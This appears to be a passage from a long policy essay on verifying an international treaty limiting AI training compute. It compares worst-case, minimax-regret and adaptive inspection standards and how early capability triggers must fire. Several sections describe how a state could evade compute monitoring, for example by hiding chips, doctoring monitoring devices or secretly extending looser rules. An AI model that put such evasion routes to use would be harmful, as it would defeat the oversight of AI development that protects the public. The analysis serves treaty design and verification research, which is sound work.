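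Those two quantities can point in opposite directions. A government that shared MIRI's view would expect a secret superintelligence to kill its own citizens along with everyone else, so it would gain nothing by cheating. The inspectors are meant for governments that don't share that view and think they would win.

### What the draft treaty requires

Under the proposal, nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The ceiling is low enough to prohibit training on a scale that companies have already reached. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. They chose a conservative figure because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, and because better algorithms will make future models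 trained at the ceiling more capable than today's.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds a limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models. It also treats any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Under this rule, a government caught at 2 × 10²⁴ operations can't argue that the run was too small to matter, whereas Smith and Nitze could argue over whether a Soviet breach mattered.

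The same draft gives governments 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it into a declared facility under continuous monitoring. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Owners must give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

Under the draft treaty's strictest rule, if the inspection agency lacks "sufficient assurance" that chips aren't doing forbidden work, their owner must switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. The draft attaches no probability to "sufficient assurance", but it puts the burden of proof on the owner. Inspectors can confirm that a chip is off with fairly simple equipment, whereas working out what a running chip is computing may take technology that nobody has built yet. The rule therefore makes a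 very high standard possible early on, but it leaves expensive hardware idle.

Switching chips off doesn't help with chips that inspectors don't know about. To find those, the draft relies on national intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. A majority of the treaty's executive council must approve each visit, and the host then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

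### What its authors concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would forgo useful AI capabilities, industry and financial markets would bear losses, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections might expose secrets. Central control of chips and surveillance of researchers could also help an authoritarian government, although Scher and colleagues expect that danger to be greater if AI development continues on its present course.

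Scher and colleagues also want to ban some research, largely for the sake of verification, though they call such a ban controversial and "normally a bad idea". By the estimate they use, the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The smallest cluster that inspectors have to watch shrinks at the same rate. If it starts at 16 H100s, it falls to about five after a year and to less than one after three years, and inspectors would then have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try, so they would restrict the research that keeps lowering the number of operations needed.

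Proponents of the precautionary position worry more about breakthroughs than about the average rate of progress. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed to train a model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such breakthrough could make a strict standard lax within days, and inspectors might not know.

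### Building a high detection probability

No single method of inspection has to be nearly perfect. If three methods have detection probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one of them catches a violation is

1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × (1 − *p*₃)

Three layers that each catch 70 per cent of violations therefore catch 97 per cent together (1 − 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). That is enough for the running case if secret progress would be decisive.

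The 97 per cent figure assumes that the three layers work independently. If they share a weakness, a cheater who finds it can defeat all three. If there is a 10 per cent chance that this has happened, the combined detection probability drops from 97 to 88 per cent, and adding more layers with the same weakness can't raise it above 90. To keep it above 96 per cent with three layers, that chance can be only slightly more than 1 per cent. Spending money on finding shared weaknesses may then improve security more than adding a fourth layer would.

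The safeguards that Aarne and Petrie propose for chip production are a good example of layers that really differ, because getting past one does little to help an attacker get past the next. To slip doctored monitoring devices through, an attacker would have to tamper with several factory machines unnoticed, corrupt the random process that sends devices to testing laboratories, control the laboratory that received them, and then hope that the final sample missed them.

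The final sampling step tests one in 1,000 finished devices. If testers sample a fraction *p* of all devices, and *n* devices are doctored, the chance of catching at least one doctored device is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At this sampling rate, the chance is 63 per cent if 1,000 devices are doctored. Raising it to 96 per cent takes about 3.2 times as much sampling, which seems feasible.

Sampling to a strict standard is affordable only when the batch of doctored devices is large. At the higher sampling rate, a batch of 100 doctored devices would still go undetected more than 70 per cent of the time, and catching it with 96 per cent probability would mean testing about one device in 32. To catch a single doctored device with the same probability, testers would have to examine 96 out of every 100. Secret training needs many chips, so sampling can help meet a strict standard against it. But sampling is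 almost useless against the theft of a powerful model from a controlled data centre, which, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, may take only one compromised device.

Layers also have to cover every route to cheating. Baker and colleagues note that a rational cheater will choose the route where it is least likely to get caught, so the overall chance of detection is only as high as the chance on that route. If three layers, each with a 70 per cent chance of detecting cheating, watch declared data centres and just one such layer looks for hidden ones, the overall chance is 70 per cent, not 97. A cheater might also combine a little hidden computing with a little misuse of declared chips. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against this, for example by setting the limit for each route at half the size of the violation that inspectors need to catch.

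### Six layers, and how soon they could work

Baker and colleagues' six layers are the best available inventory of what a strict standard could draw on.

| Layer | What it could catch | How soon | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Forbidden work, from records that the chip itself signs | After major security work | Owners might have to replace millions of chips |
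| Taps on data passing between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | After development and testing | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors for power and heat, plus re-runs of declared work | Computing that the declared work can't explain | After unsolved technical problems | Small violations fit inside the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything that staff know about | With little preparation | Depends on how many people know, and their loyalty |
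| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in a cover story | With little preparation | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites as well as misuse of known ones | Already at work | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Chips that monitor themselves would give the clearest view of what they compute, but existing ones have a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high certification. If existing chips can't be made secure, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues think that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data centre chips in 2023. External taps and sensors would avoid some of this cost because technicians could add them to chips already in use, but a system with small margins of error might still need one device per chip, or millions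 in total.

The three layers that rely on people could start soonest, but they are probably the least independent of one another. A state that confined its secret project to a small, carefully vetted and closely watched team would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence together. Confining a project to such a team is hard today. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. Baker and colleagues expect projects to need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering, so these layers may weaken just as a secret lead becomes more valuable.

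A mixture of human and technical checks looks stronger. A state that wanted to sabotage chip monitors would need engineers to find the flaw and technicians to exploit it, and any of them might talk. Hiding a data centre underwater to escape satellites would probably mean hiring one of the few firms that know how to build one. In both cases, trying to evade one check makes the cheater more likely to be caught by another, so the checks work better together than if their chances of detection were independent.

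Timing is the larger difficulty for anyone who wants a strict standard soon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that the vast majority of the methods it reviews need years of research. One design for a secure monitor attached to existing chips might be ready to install in under two years. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of this work adds that closely monitoring large data centres gives cheaters a reason to spread training across many small ones, and that methods that infer a chip's activity from outside are hard to protect against a determined opponent.

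Scher and Thiergart remain hopeful because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. In practice, a government that demanded 96 per cent detection now would be asking for foreign inspectors inside its rival's data centres and for many chips to be switched off.

### Ten accusations and no cheats

A strict standard also leads to more false accusations. Suppose inspectors screen 500 sites in one country every year, and the screening wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest ones. If nobody is cheating, inspectors would still falsely accuse about ten sites a year. If one site is cheating and the screening is 96 per cent likely to flag it, inspectors would flag about eleven sites, ten of them innocent.

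Adding layers makes false alarms more common if any one layer can raise the alarm. Three independent layers with a 2 per cent false alarm rate each will flag nearly 6 per cent of honest sites, or 29 a year. Inspectors could wait until two of the three raise an alarm. That cuts false accusations to about one every 20 months, but if each layer catches 70 per cent of violations, the combined detection probability falls from 97 to 78 per cent. The rule for combining layers therefore matters about as much as the layers themselves, and a treaty that specified only the equipment would leave that rule undecided.

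The obvious remedy is to investigate each alarm before making a finding. The *Tentative Draft* gives a suspected government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and a challenge inspection can follow. That leaves some time to act even if the response window is only two months. But the draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country unless the council changes the limit, so 29 alarms would exceed the quota if each required an inspection.

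Mistakes that the second look misses could be extremely dangerous. The draft lets governments sabotage computers or use military force to destroy chips if there is "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence. It calls these measures a last resort and requires governments to try sanctions and other steps first, except in emergencies. A government that has adopted worst-case reasoning will be inclined to see an emergency. It might then attack a nuclear-armed state over a data centre that was not training any AI.

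### Where the worst case stops

The possibility of war over a false alarm also exposes a weakness in the reasoning. If strictness and laxity could both end in catastrophe, a government can't choose between them with a rule of avoiding the worst outcome. The rule also sets no limit on strictness. A government that finds a 4 per cent chance of missing a decisive violation intolerable would still be uncomfortable with 1 per cent, and the same fear that justifies monitoring clusters of 16 chips would justify monitoring clusters of eight. Taken to its end, the argument requires proof that nobody is cheating anywhere. The metaphysical school demanded such proof, and Krass thought no verification system could provide it. Aarne and Petrie agree that it would be very hard to prove conclusively that no government has a secret data centre.

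Scher and colleagues at MIRI consider the worry that their treaty is too lenient because it allows AI chips to go on existing, so a state that renounced it could build superintelligence quickly. If the parties scrapped all the chips and the factories that make them, such a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. The researchers reject this option in order to keep the safe uses of existing AI, and they admit that they may not have struck the best balance. Their approach is sensible, but it weighs the worst case against the benefits of AI rather than designing for the worst case alone.

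A better reply is to bound the worst case by specifying a violation, its size and a deadline. The parties might agree to treat a secret run of 10²⁴ operations, completed within 60 days, as certain to be decisive, and to require a 96 per cent chance of catching it in that time. An H100 chip can perform at most 990 trillion operations a second, so this run would take about 195 chips at full speed, or 390 at a more realistic half speed. Inspectors would then have to show, with the required confidence, that nobody has hidden a few hundred chips, rather than prove that there are no hidden chips at all.

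This looks more achievable. Aarne and Petrie think a census could reduce unaccounted-for computing to a level comparable with other marginal sources, such as consumer chips. A cheater that hid fewer chips would also need more time. Sixteen H100s would take two years to complete the run at full speed and four years at half speed, which would give inspectors many more chances to find them. Brown's double bind partly returns, because less conspicuous cheating is also slower.

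The limit must still be one that inspectors can verify, and MIRI's is low enough to make that difficult. Baker and colleagues designed their layers to catch the use of thousands of chips over several months, and they warn that catching smaller violations would require more precise and intrusive methods. A run on 390 chips for two months is well below that scale. So the six layers, even fully developed, might not be enough to enforce the limit that MIRI considers safe without the draft's much tighter control over where chips are.

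The limit would also go out of date. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a cheater would need only about 43 chips after two years, instead of 390, to get the same capability. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit or, as Scher and colleagues prefer, stop the research that improves the algorithms.

With those bounds in place, the precautionary position is more modest than its critics suppose. Negotiators assume that a secret lead would be decisive, though this is disputed, and still weigh trade-offs on everything else, so the charge that the position demands certainty fails. But a government that puts the chance of a decisive lead at 1 per cent would still have to accept idle chips, restricted research and foreign inspectors to guard against something it doesn't expect to happen.

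## The regret position: a standard that is never badly wrong

A government wastes most of the money it spends on strict inspection if a secret lead would never have been decisive, but it loses far more if it saves the money and the lead turns out to be decisive. The regret position puts both mistakes on one scale without requiring anyone to estimate the odds, which is appealing when experts can't agree on them.

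For each way the world might be, the regret of a choice is how much worse its outcome would be than that of the best available choice. The minimax regret rule picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. The American statistician Leonard Savage introduced the rule in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), though he disliked the name. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972) he calls the quantity "loss", partly because "regret" suggests that people always learn what they missed. That may not be true in AI verification, since a government that deterred every violation might never find out whether a lead would have been decisive.

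### Three standards and three verdicts

Suppose the negotiators in the running case can choose among three standards. A lax one detects 35 per cent of violations, and a state loses 1 unit through inspections, exposed secrets and idle chips. A middle one detects 75 per cent, with a loss of 4, and a strict one detects 97 per cent, with a loss of 40. If the rival cheats undetected and the lead is decisive, the state loses 200. A rival caught in time does no harm.

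Suppose also that the cheater knows whether a lead would be decisive, even though the negotiators don't. This is a harsh assumption, but a government deciding whether to cheat may have results from its own laboratories that nobody had when the treaty was signed.

If a lead is not decisive, a 33 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. All three standards exceed that, so the rival complies and the only loss is the spending on inspection. If a lead is decisive, deterrence requires a 96 per cent chance of detection, which only the strict standard provides. Under the lax standard, the rival cheats and has a 65 per cent chance of escaping detection, so the victim expects to lose 0.65 × 200 = 130, plus the 1 it spent on inspection. Under the middle standard, the chance of escape is 25 per cent, so the victim expects to lose 0.25 × 200 = 50, plus 4 for inspection.

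| Standard | Total cost if not decisive | Total cost if decisive | Regret if not decisive | Regret if decisive | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax (35%) | 1 | 131 | 0 | 91 | 91 |
| Middle (75%) | 4 | 54 | 3 | 14 | 14 |
| Strict (97%) | 40 | 40 | 39 | 0 | 39 |

The worst-case rule compares the highest total in each row (131, 54 and 40) and picks the strict standard, which has the lowest. Minimax regret picks the middle standard. The expected-value rule needs a probability, *q*, that a lead is decisive. The average total is then 1 + 130*q* for the lax standard, 4 + 50*q* for the middle one and 40 for the strict one. The lax standard has the lowest average when *q* is below about 4 per cent, the middle one from there up to 72 per cent, and the strict one above that.

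Two governments using expected value would therefore choose the same standard even if one put the odds at 5 per cent and the other at 70. Choosing the middle standard without knowing the odds is also a fairly small mistake. If the true probability is 1 per cent, the middle standard's average loss is 2.2 higher than the lax standard's, and if the probability is 90 per cent, its average loss is 9 higher than the strict standard's.

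### Why Savage rejected the plain worst case

Savage illustrated his objection to the worst-case rule with a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one costs 1 unit. Using it gains 1 unit if it is sound and causes an injury equivalent to losing 10 if it isn't. Anyone who only wants to limit the worst outcome will throw the ladder away, however many tests suggest it is sound, because any test might be wrong. Savage thought this absurd. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves a similar result for choices between an existing policy and a new one whose effects the data can't settle. The worst-case rule selects the existing policy whatever the data show.

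The same thing happens in the running case. Suppose the negotiators can commission a study of takeoff before they choose, and the study gives the right answer nine times in ten. A government could choose the strict standard if the study finds that a lead would be decisive, and the middle standard otherwise. Doing so would reduce its largest regret from 14 to 6.6. But a government that judges each option by its worst case would ignore the study, because if a lead is decisive, the average loss is 41.4 from following the study and 40 from strict inspection.

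Savage did not think minimax regret was always sensible either. He imagined an offer, in the early 1950s, of an even-money bet that petrol engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Under the rule, one would toss a coin to decide whether to accept, though almost anyone would have bet against obsolescence, because the rule doesn't account for what people know about the odds. Savage found it acceptable mainly when the largest regret it allows is small compared with what the alternatives risk. The middle standard roughly passes that test, since its largest regret is 14, compared with 39 and 91 for the alternatives. By 1971, when he wrote the preface to the revised edition, Savage had lost faith in the rule and listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

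Others kept using the rule, including the economist Charles Manski, who has spent years applying it to public policy. His lecture series *Social Planning under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2023) covers tuberculosis treatment, trials of COVID-19 drugs and climate policy. He uses the rule because credible research often narrows the range of a policy's possible effects without determining them exactly, and a government still has to choose, as he explains in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025).

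Britain's National Grid uses the minimax regret rule each year, under the name "least worst regret", to help decide which parts of the electricity network to reinforce. In *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, Anderson and Zachary (2022) explain that the rule appeals because nobody can sensibly assign a probability to, for example, Britain heating its homes with hydrogen in 2040, and because a public body choosing between firms' projects wants a clear procedure that doesn't look like favouritism. They also ran a small test on random problems with two scenarios and three options, as in the running case. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret, a modest improvement of about 4 per cent.

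### An option that nobody chooses

Now suppose a diplomat proposes a joint project in which A and B do their most advanced AI research in one laboratory. Each state's loss would be 60 if a lead is not decisive, because they would share secrets and give up control for little benefit. The loss would be only 10 if a lead is decisive, because neither could get ahead of the other.

| Option | Total cost if not decisive | Total cost if decisive | Largest regret without the project | Largest regret with it |
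|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 1 | 131 | 91 | 121 |
| Middle | 4 | 54 | 14 | 44 |
| Strict | 40 | 40 | 39 | 39 |
| Joint project | 60 | 10 | – | 59 |

Minimax regret now picks the strict standard. The joint project has lowered the best possible cost in the world where a lead is decisive from 40 to 10, which adds 30 to every inspection standard's regret there. The middle standard's largest regret rises to 44, while the strict standard's stays at 39 because it comes from the world where a lead is not decisive. The negotiators have therefore switched from middle to strict, even though nobody wants the joint project and no inspection standard's cost or performance has changed.

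Savage took this objection from the statistician Herman Chernoff and illustrated it with a shopper who learns that the butcher also has geese and so asks for a duck instead of a chicken.

With the joint project available, minimax regret selects the strict standard, even though that standard never has the lowest average cost, whatever the probability that a lead is decisive. The middle standard costs less than the project up to a probability of 56 per cent, and the project costs less above that. Strict comes closest at 56 per cent, where it costs 40 and the other two cost 32. Tossing a coin between the middle standard and the joint project would also cost 32 on average whether or not a lead is decisive, which is less than the strict standard costs in either case.

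Anyone who can add options to the list can exploit this. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option has a lower loss than every other option in some scenario, adding another option with suitable losses can make it the minimax regret choice. In the running case, both hawks and doves could do this. A dove could propose that the two states drop all limits and trade chips freely, and claim a benefit of 90 if a lead is not decisive and a loss of 140 if it is. The largest regrets would then be 91 for lax, 94 for middle, 130 for strict and 100 for free trade, so the rule would pick lax.

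### What defenders can reply

Savage replied that the rule is only a rule of thumb for people who have no agreed idea of "best", and he never claimed that it finds the best choice. He added that switching between two options because a third is mentioned looks less strange in a group. A banquet committee that was about to settle on chicken might well compromise on duck once somebody mentions goose.

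Savage had in mind a version of the rule for people who must act together but disagree about the odds. Each member uses their own probabilities to work out how much worse each option looks than their favourite. The group then picks the option that minimises the largest shortfall. If A puts the chance of a decisive lead at 1 per cent and B puts it at 10 per cent, the largest shortfall is 5 for lax, 2.2 for middle and 37.7 for strict, so they choose middle. Savage called this undemocratic because one member's opinion counts as much as everyone else's combined, but two sovereign states might like that feature. A more serious problem is that he assumed that members share the same preferences, as jurors do, whereas A and B each hope to win.

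Manski (2011), in *Actualist rationality*, replies more boldly that a decision-maker needs a reasonable choice only from the list of options it faces, so what it would have chosen from another list doesn't matter. On this view, any rule is rational if it never picks an option that another option beats outright. The argument is persuasive for a doctor choosing between two drugs, but less so for treaty negotiators, who are still arguing about what belongs on the list. The strict standard may also fail Manski's test, because a coin toss between the middle standard and the joint project beats it.

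A defender could accept that point and let the negotiators use lotteries. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that when the choice is between two options and either might turn out better, minimax regret always recommends a lottery if one is allowed. With the three original standards, the best lottery gives middle a 78 per cent chance and strict a 22 per cent chance, which reduces the largest regret from 14 to about 11. Once the joint project is available, it replaces strict in the best lottery. Lotteries therefore remove the worst absurdity, but the answer still depends on which options are listed. A president would also probably struggle to defend to the Senate a level of inspection chosen by lottery.

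Anderson and Zachary suggest a more practical remedy, which is to compare each option with the median cost in each scenario instead of the lowest, so that one very low-cost option has less influence. In the running case, this version of the rule picks the middle standard from the original three, and still does after the hawk or the dove adds an option. A negotiator could presumably shift the median by adding several similar proposals, so the parties would do better to agree on the list of options before anyone estimates costs.

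### When the costs are disputed too

So far everyone has disagreed only about whether a lead would be decisive, but in practice they would also argue about the loss of 200 and the strict inspection cost of 40. With the other figures and the original three standards unchanged, minimax regret picks the middle standard for any loss between 15 and 300. It picks strict if the loss is above 300 or if strict inspection costs less than 27.5. Negotiators who disagree within those limits can stop arguing, because the answer is the same. But somebody who thinks a secret superintelligence would kill everyone will put the loss far above 300, and then minimax regret and the worst-case rule both pick strict.

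Negotiators can handle such a dispute by treating every disputed figure as another scenario. Manski's lecture on climate policy does something like this, since economists disagree both about climate models and about how much weight to give to future generations. But extreme figures then determine which standard is chosen. If A says the loss would be 200 and B says 1,000, and the negotiators include both, the middle standard's largest regret rises from 14 to 214 and the choice shifts to the strict standard. A state that dislikes inspectors can respond by claiming that strict inspection would cost 400, which shifts the choice back to the middle standard.

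Adding more moderate scenarios doesn't help much. Anderson and Zachary show that if planners are adjusting a single quantity, such as the detection probability, and each scenario has one best setting, with results getting worse on either side of it, at most two scenarios determine the answer. This would hold even if the negotiators collected scenarios from fifty experts. They would then argue about which scenarios to include instead of how probable each one is.

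### Testing a standard until it fails

Robert Lempert and colleagues developed robust decision-making at RAND for disputes of this kind. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) uses the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where the people involved do not know, or do not agree on, how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) warns that relying on predictions in such cases can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

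RAND's analysts had argued about what their models were good for since at least 1982. That year, as a British fleet sailed to the Falklands, sceptics challenged the colleagues who ran RAND's combat simulations to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight. A model that can't predict is still useful in Lempert's method, which runs it many times with different assumptions. Analysts test a proposed policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, look for what the failures have in common, and revise the policy to deal with them.

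In an early study, Lempert and a colleague compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, both together, and neither. They ran a model with thirty uncertain inputs, using 1,611 sets of values. All of these sets fitted the economic record from 1950 to 2000, but their forecasts of emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. Taxes and subsidies together did well across a wide range of these futures and had the smallest maximum regret. Analysts using this method often measure regret, but they usually count the futures in which a policy does acceptably well, so the single worst future has less influence on the choice.

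In the running case, suppose a standard fails when its regret is above 20, and the loss from decisive cheating can range from 10 to 1,000. The lax standard fails if a lead is decisive and the loss is above about 58. The strict standard fails if a lead is not decisive, or if it is decisive but the loss is below 64. The middle standard fails only if a lead is decisive and the loss is above 224.

The middle standard fails because a state that knows a lead would be decisive isn't deterred by a 75 per cent chance of getting caught when the penalty is only 2. A penalty of 17 would deter it. Suppose the parties can raise the penalty to that level by agreeing on sanctions in advance and keeping computing in reserve so that the victim can resume its own training at once, and that this adds 10 units of loss. The repaired standard then has a total loss of 14 whether or not a lead is decisive. When it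 is added to the original three, its largest regret is 13, against 39 for the next best. It is also the best choice under the worst-case rule, and under expected value whenever the chance of a decisive lead is above 20 per cent.

The 10 is a guess, but minimax regret would still favour the repair at any value below 23.5. It is harder to know whether the other side would impose the penalty, and a harsher penalty also makes a false alarm more harmful to an honest state. Even so, finding a better option has done more here to bring the three rules into agreement than arguing about which rule is right. Lempert and his colleagues often look for a different kind of repair, in which a government starts with a modest policy and decides in advance which developments would make it adopt a stronger one.

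## The adaptive position: standards that tighten as capability evidence arrives

Much of the disagreement about AI concerns the future. A government may be sure that today's models can't give anyone a decisive lead but accept that models in three years might. Under the adaptive position, A and B therefore write two standards into one treaty, a tolerable one for today and a stricter one for later. The trigger is the observation that brings the stricter standard into force.

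The saving could be large. Suppose the earlier costs of 4 for the middle standard (75 per cent detection) and 40 for the strict one (97 per cent) are totals for a ten-year treaty, spread evenly. If the trigger comes after six years, the cost is 2.4 before it and 16 after it, or 18.4 in all. If the trigger never comes, the total is 4.

Deterrence also favours a standard that can change. If governments first put the chance that a lead would be decisive at 1 per cent, and evidence raises that estimate to 50 per cent, the deterrence threshold rises from 43 per cent to 93 per cent. A fixed standard will therefore be needlessly strict at the start or too weak by the end. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds that the response window shrinks during a pause as computing power grows, so a fixed detection deadline eventually fails.

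If the parties wait to renegotiate until the evidence arrives, they may take too long. Scher and colleagues note that START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. A stricter standard is also easier for both sides to accept before a worrying result comes in, because neither can be sure which of them it would hold back. By the time the result arrives, one side will probably know that it is ahead. Aarne and Petrie make a similar point about voting: a state may let a large majority overrule individual states if it is unsure enough whether it would ever be in the minority.

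### What inspectors would watch, and what would change

The treaty has to name something inspectors can observe. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that beforehand, so their draft limits the number of operations used in training instead. A trigger for changing those limits is easier to base on capability, because inspectors can test models that already exist. Under the draft, the treaty's technical body may test any declared model and use the results to decide whether the limits need to change. It would also track new prompting methods, since one might make an old model perform much better.

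A model that complies with the draft has normally been trained with at most 10²⁴ operations, so these tests measure algorithmic progress only at that scale. Inspectors are worried about a secret run ten times larger, and they would still have to estimate what it could produce.

The agreement needs to define the stricter step in as much detail as the trigger. A and B might agree to raise the required chance of detection from 75 per cent within 60 days to 96 per cent within 30, and list the extra inspections and equipment this would take. If they promised only "enhanced verification", they would have to negotiate the details after the trigger had been met.

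Scher and colleagues describe some steps of this kind, though evidence of capability doesn't trigger them. In one variant of their plan, governments would have ten days to bring data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalent chips under monitoring, and a further 30 days for those with more than 10,000. This phasing might suit intelligence agencies that are still building up their search, but it would also give states more time to hide chips.

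Scher and colleagues also sketch a longer, hypothetical path in six stages. The United States and China start with joint declarations, then set up secure hotlines, give advance notice of large training runs and test verification methods. The full treaty takes effect only in the fourth stage, and the last two stages prepare for superintelligence and then introduce it safely. Each stage depends on trust built in earlier ones. An adaptive treaty would need a different kind of timetable, because AI capability may rise while trust is falling.

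### How early the trigger has to be

Inspectors can't install a stricter standard overnight, so the trigger has to come before the danger does. Let X be the capability level by which the stricter standard must be working, and T the level that triggers it. If capability doubles every D months and installation takes L months, capability will have reached T × 2^(L/D) by the time the equipment is ready. That must not exceed X, so

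T ≤ X / 2^(L/D)

If installation takes 12 months and capability doubles every four months, capability will double three times before installation is finished, so the trigger can be no higher than an eighth of the danger level. If capability doubles every seven months, the trigger can be as high as about three-tenths of the danger level.

The best-known doubling times come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. It measures how long a task can be, in a skilled person's working time, for a model to complete it half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at about seven months over 2019–2025 but only 89 days since 2024. More recent estimates fall in between. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave 4.2 months for a version of the measure that requires 80 per cent success, and Anthropic's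 *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave roughly four months.

Installation time depends on the step. The MIRI draft allows 120 days for gathering chips into declared sites. Scher and colleagues think technicians could refit existing chips with secure monitoring in one to two years if inspectors were already tracking the chips. But they expect that developing the monitoring would first take two to five years, so the whole job would take at least about three years.

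| Installation time | Highest safe trigger if capability doubles every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 39% of danger level | 50% | 67% |
| 12 months | 6% | 13% | 30% |
| 24 months | 0.3% | 1.6% | 9% |
| 36 months | 0.02% | 0.2% | 3% |

For steps that take two years or more, the capability trigger must be set so low that models may well have passed it already. In that case, the parties have no reason to wait and should start the work when they sign.

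L also has to include every other delay. If installation takes 12 months, inspectors test models every three months, and the parties need two months to argue about the results, L rises from 12 months to 17. With a four-month doubling time, that lowers the trigger from an eighth of the danger level to a nineteenth.

Misjudging the doubling time also causes harm. If the parties plan for a doubling time of seven months and it is actually four, capability reaches the danger level about seven months after the trigger, and the stricter standard takes effect five months too late. If they plan for four months and it is actually seven, the standard takes effect nine months early, and they undergo strict inspection before they need it.

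The trigger may have to be set close to what models can already do. Suppose the danger level is a model that can do a month of skilled work, about 170 hours. If installation takes 12 months and the length of work models can do doubles every four months, the trigger is about 21 hours. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours that spring. A and B would need better tests before they could use this trigger, and they might find that the best models had already passed it.

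The formula also assumes a constant doubling time, and a fast takeoff would violate that assumption. Suppose the first doubling after the trigger takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time than the last. Capability then grows about seventeenfold in 12 months, rather than the eightfold that a constant four-month doubling time would give. All the doublings would fit into 20 months, so an installation that starts at the trigger and takes 20 months would finish too late, however high the danger level was.

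### Who signs, and what happens if one side refuses

Somebody has to certify that the trigger has occurred, and a state that plans to cheat will want to prevent that. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can immediately lower the training ceiling or the permitted size of unmonitored clusters if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. The United States and China, the council's first members, each have a veto, so either could end the tighter limits after a month if it had something to hide.

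Aarne and Petrie would write the rules into the chips. Each new set of rules would need signatures from all the approvers, probably a few major states or blocs. It would expire after perhaps three months, and any chip without a newer set would lock down. Nobody could avoid a stricter rule by declining to install it, but any approver could threaten to shut down the whole industry by refusing to sign. A state that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips might even welcome a shutdown, since only its rivals would suffer.

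Aarne and Petrie propose letting some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the old rules when they can't all agree on new ones. This keeps the industry running, but under the looser standard. If too few signatures are enough, a state could also publicly agree to a stricter rule while secretly signing an extension of the old one for some of its own data centres. Chips could counter this by reporting which version of the rules they run, or each state could keep its signing key inside a secure device that won't sign two conflicting versions.

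These remedies work less well with only two parties. If an extension needs a majority, both A and B must agree, so either can still force a shutdown. If one signature is enough, either can keep the old rules in place. Requiring unanimous approval of new rules also lets the approver most tolerant of risk decide how strict they can become, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge.

The treaty could reverse the default by applying the stricter standard from a fixed date unless both states certified that it was unnecessary. A state could then no longer preserve the looser standard by refusing to sign. But A might refuse to certify simply because strict inspection hurts B more. A time limit would reduce that temptation. For example, the stricter standard could last six months while experts from both sides examined the evidence.

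### Whether the standard can loosen again

Aarne and Petrie discuss a ratchet that lets rules become more permissive but never stricter. Chip makers could create it by never forcing updates, since owners would then install only the versions that gave them more freedom. This would protect owners against abusive new rules, but Aarne and Petrie think it is often better to start permissively and tighten the rules if evidence confirms a risk, which the ratchet would prevent. They make an exception for the aftermath of a major AI accident, when governments might agree to ban all large computations and then allow them again one type at a time.

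A standard that could only tighten would suit people who expect political pressure to weaken the treaty, but it would make every mistaken tightening permanent. In the ten-year example, strict inspection costs 3.6 more per year than the middle standard. A false trigger at the end of the first year would therefore cost an extra 32.4 if the parties could never undo it, and 3.6 if they could undo it a year later. Governments that feared the larger cost would presumably insist on a trigger so high that the tightening might come too late.

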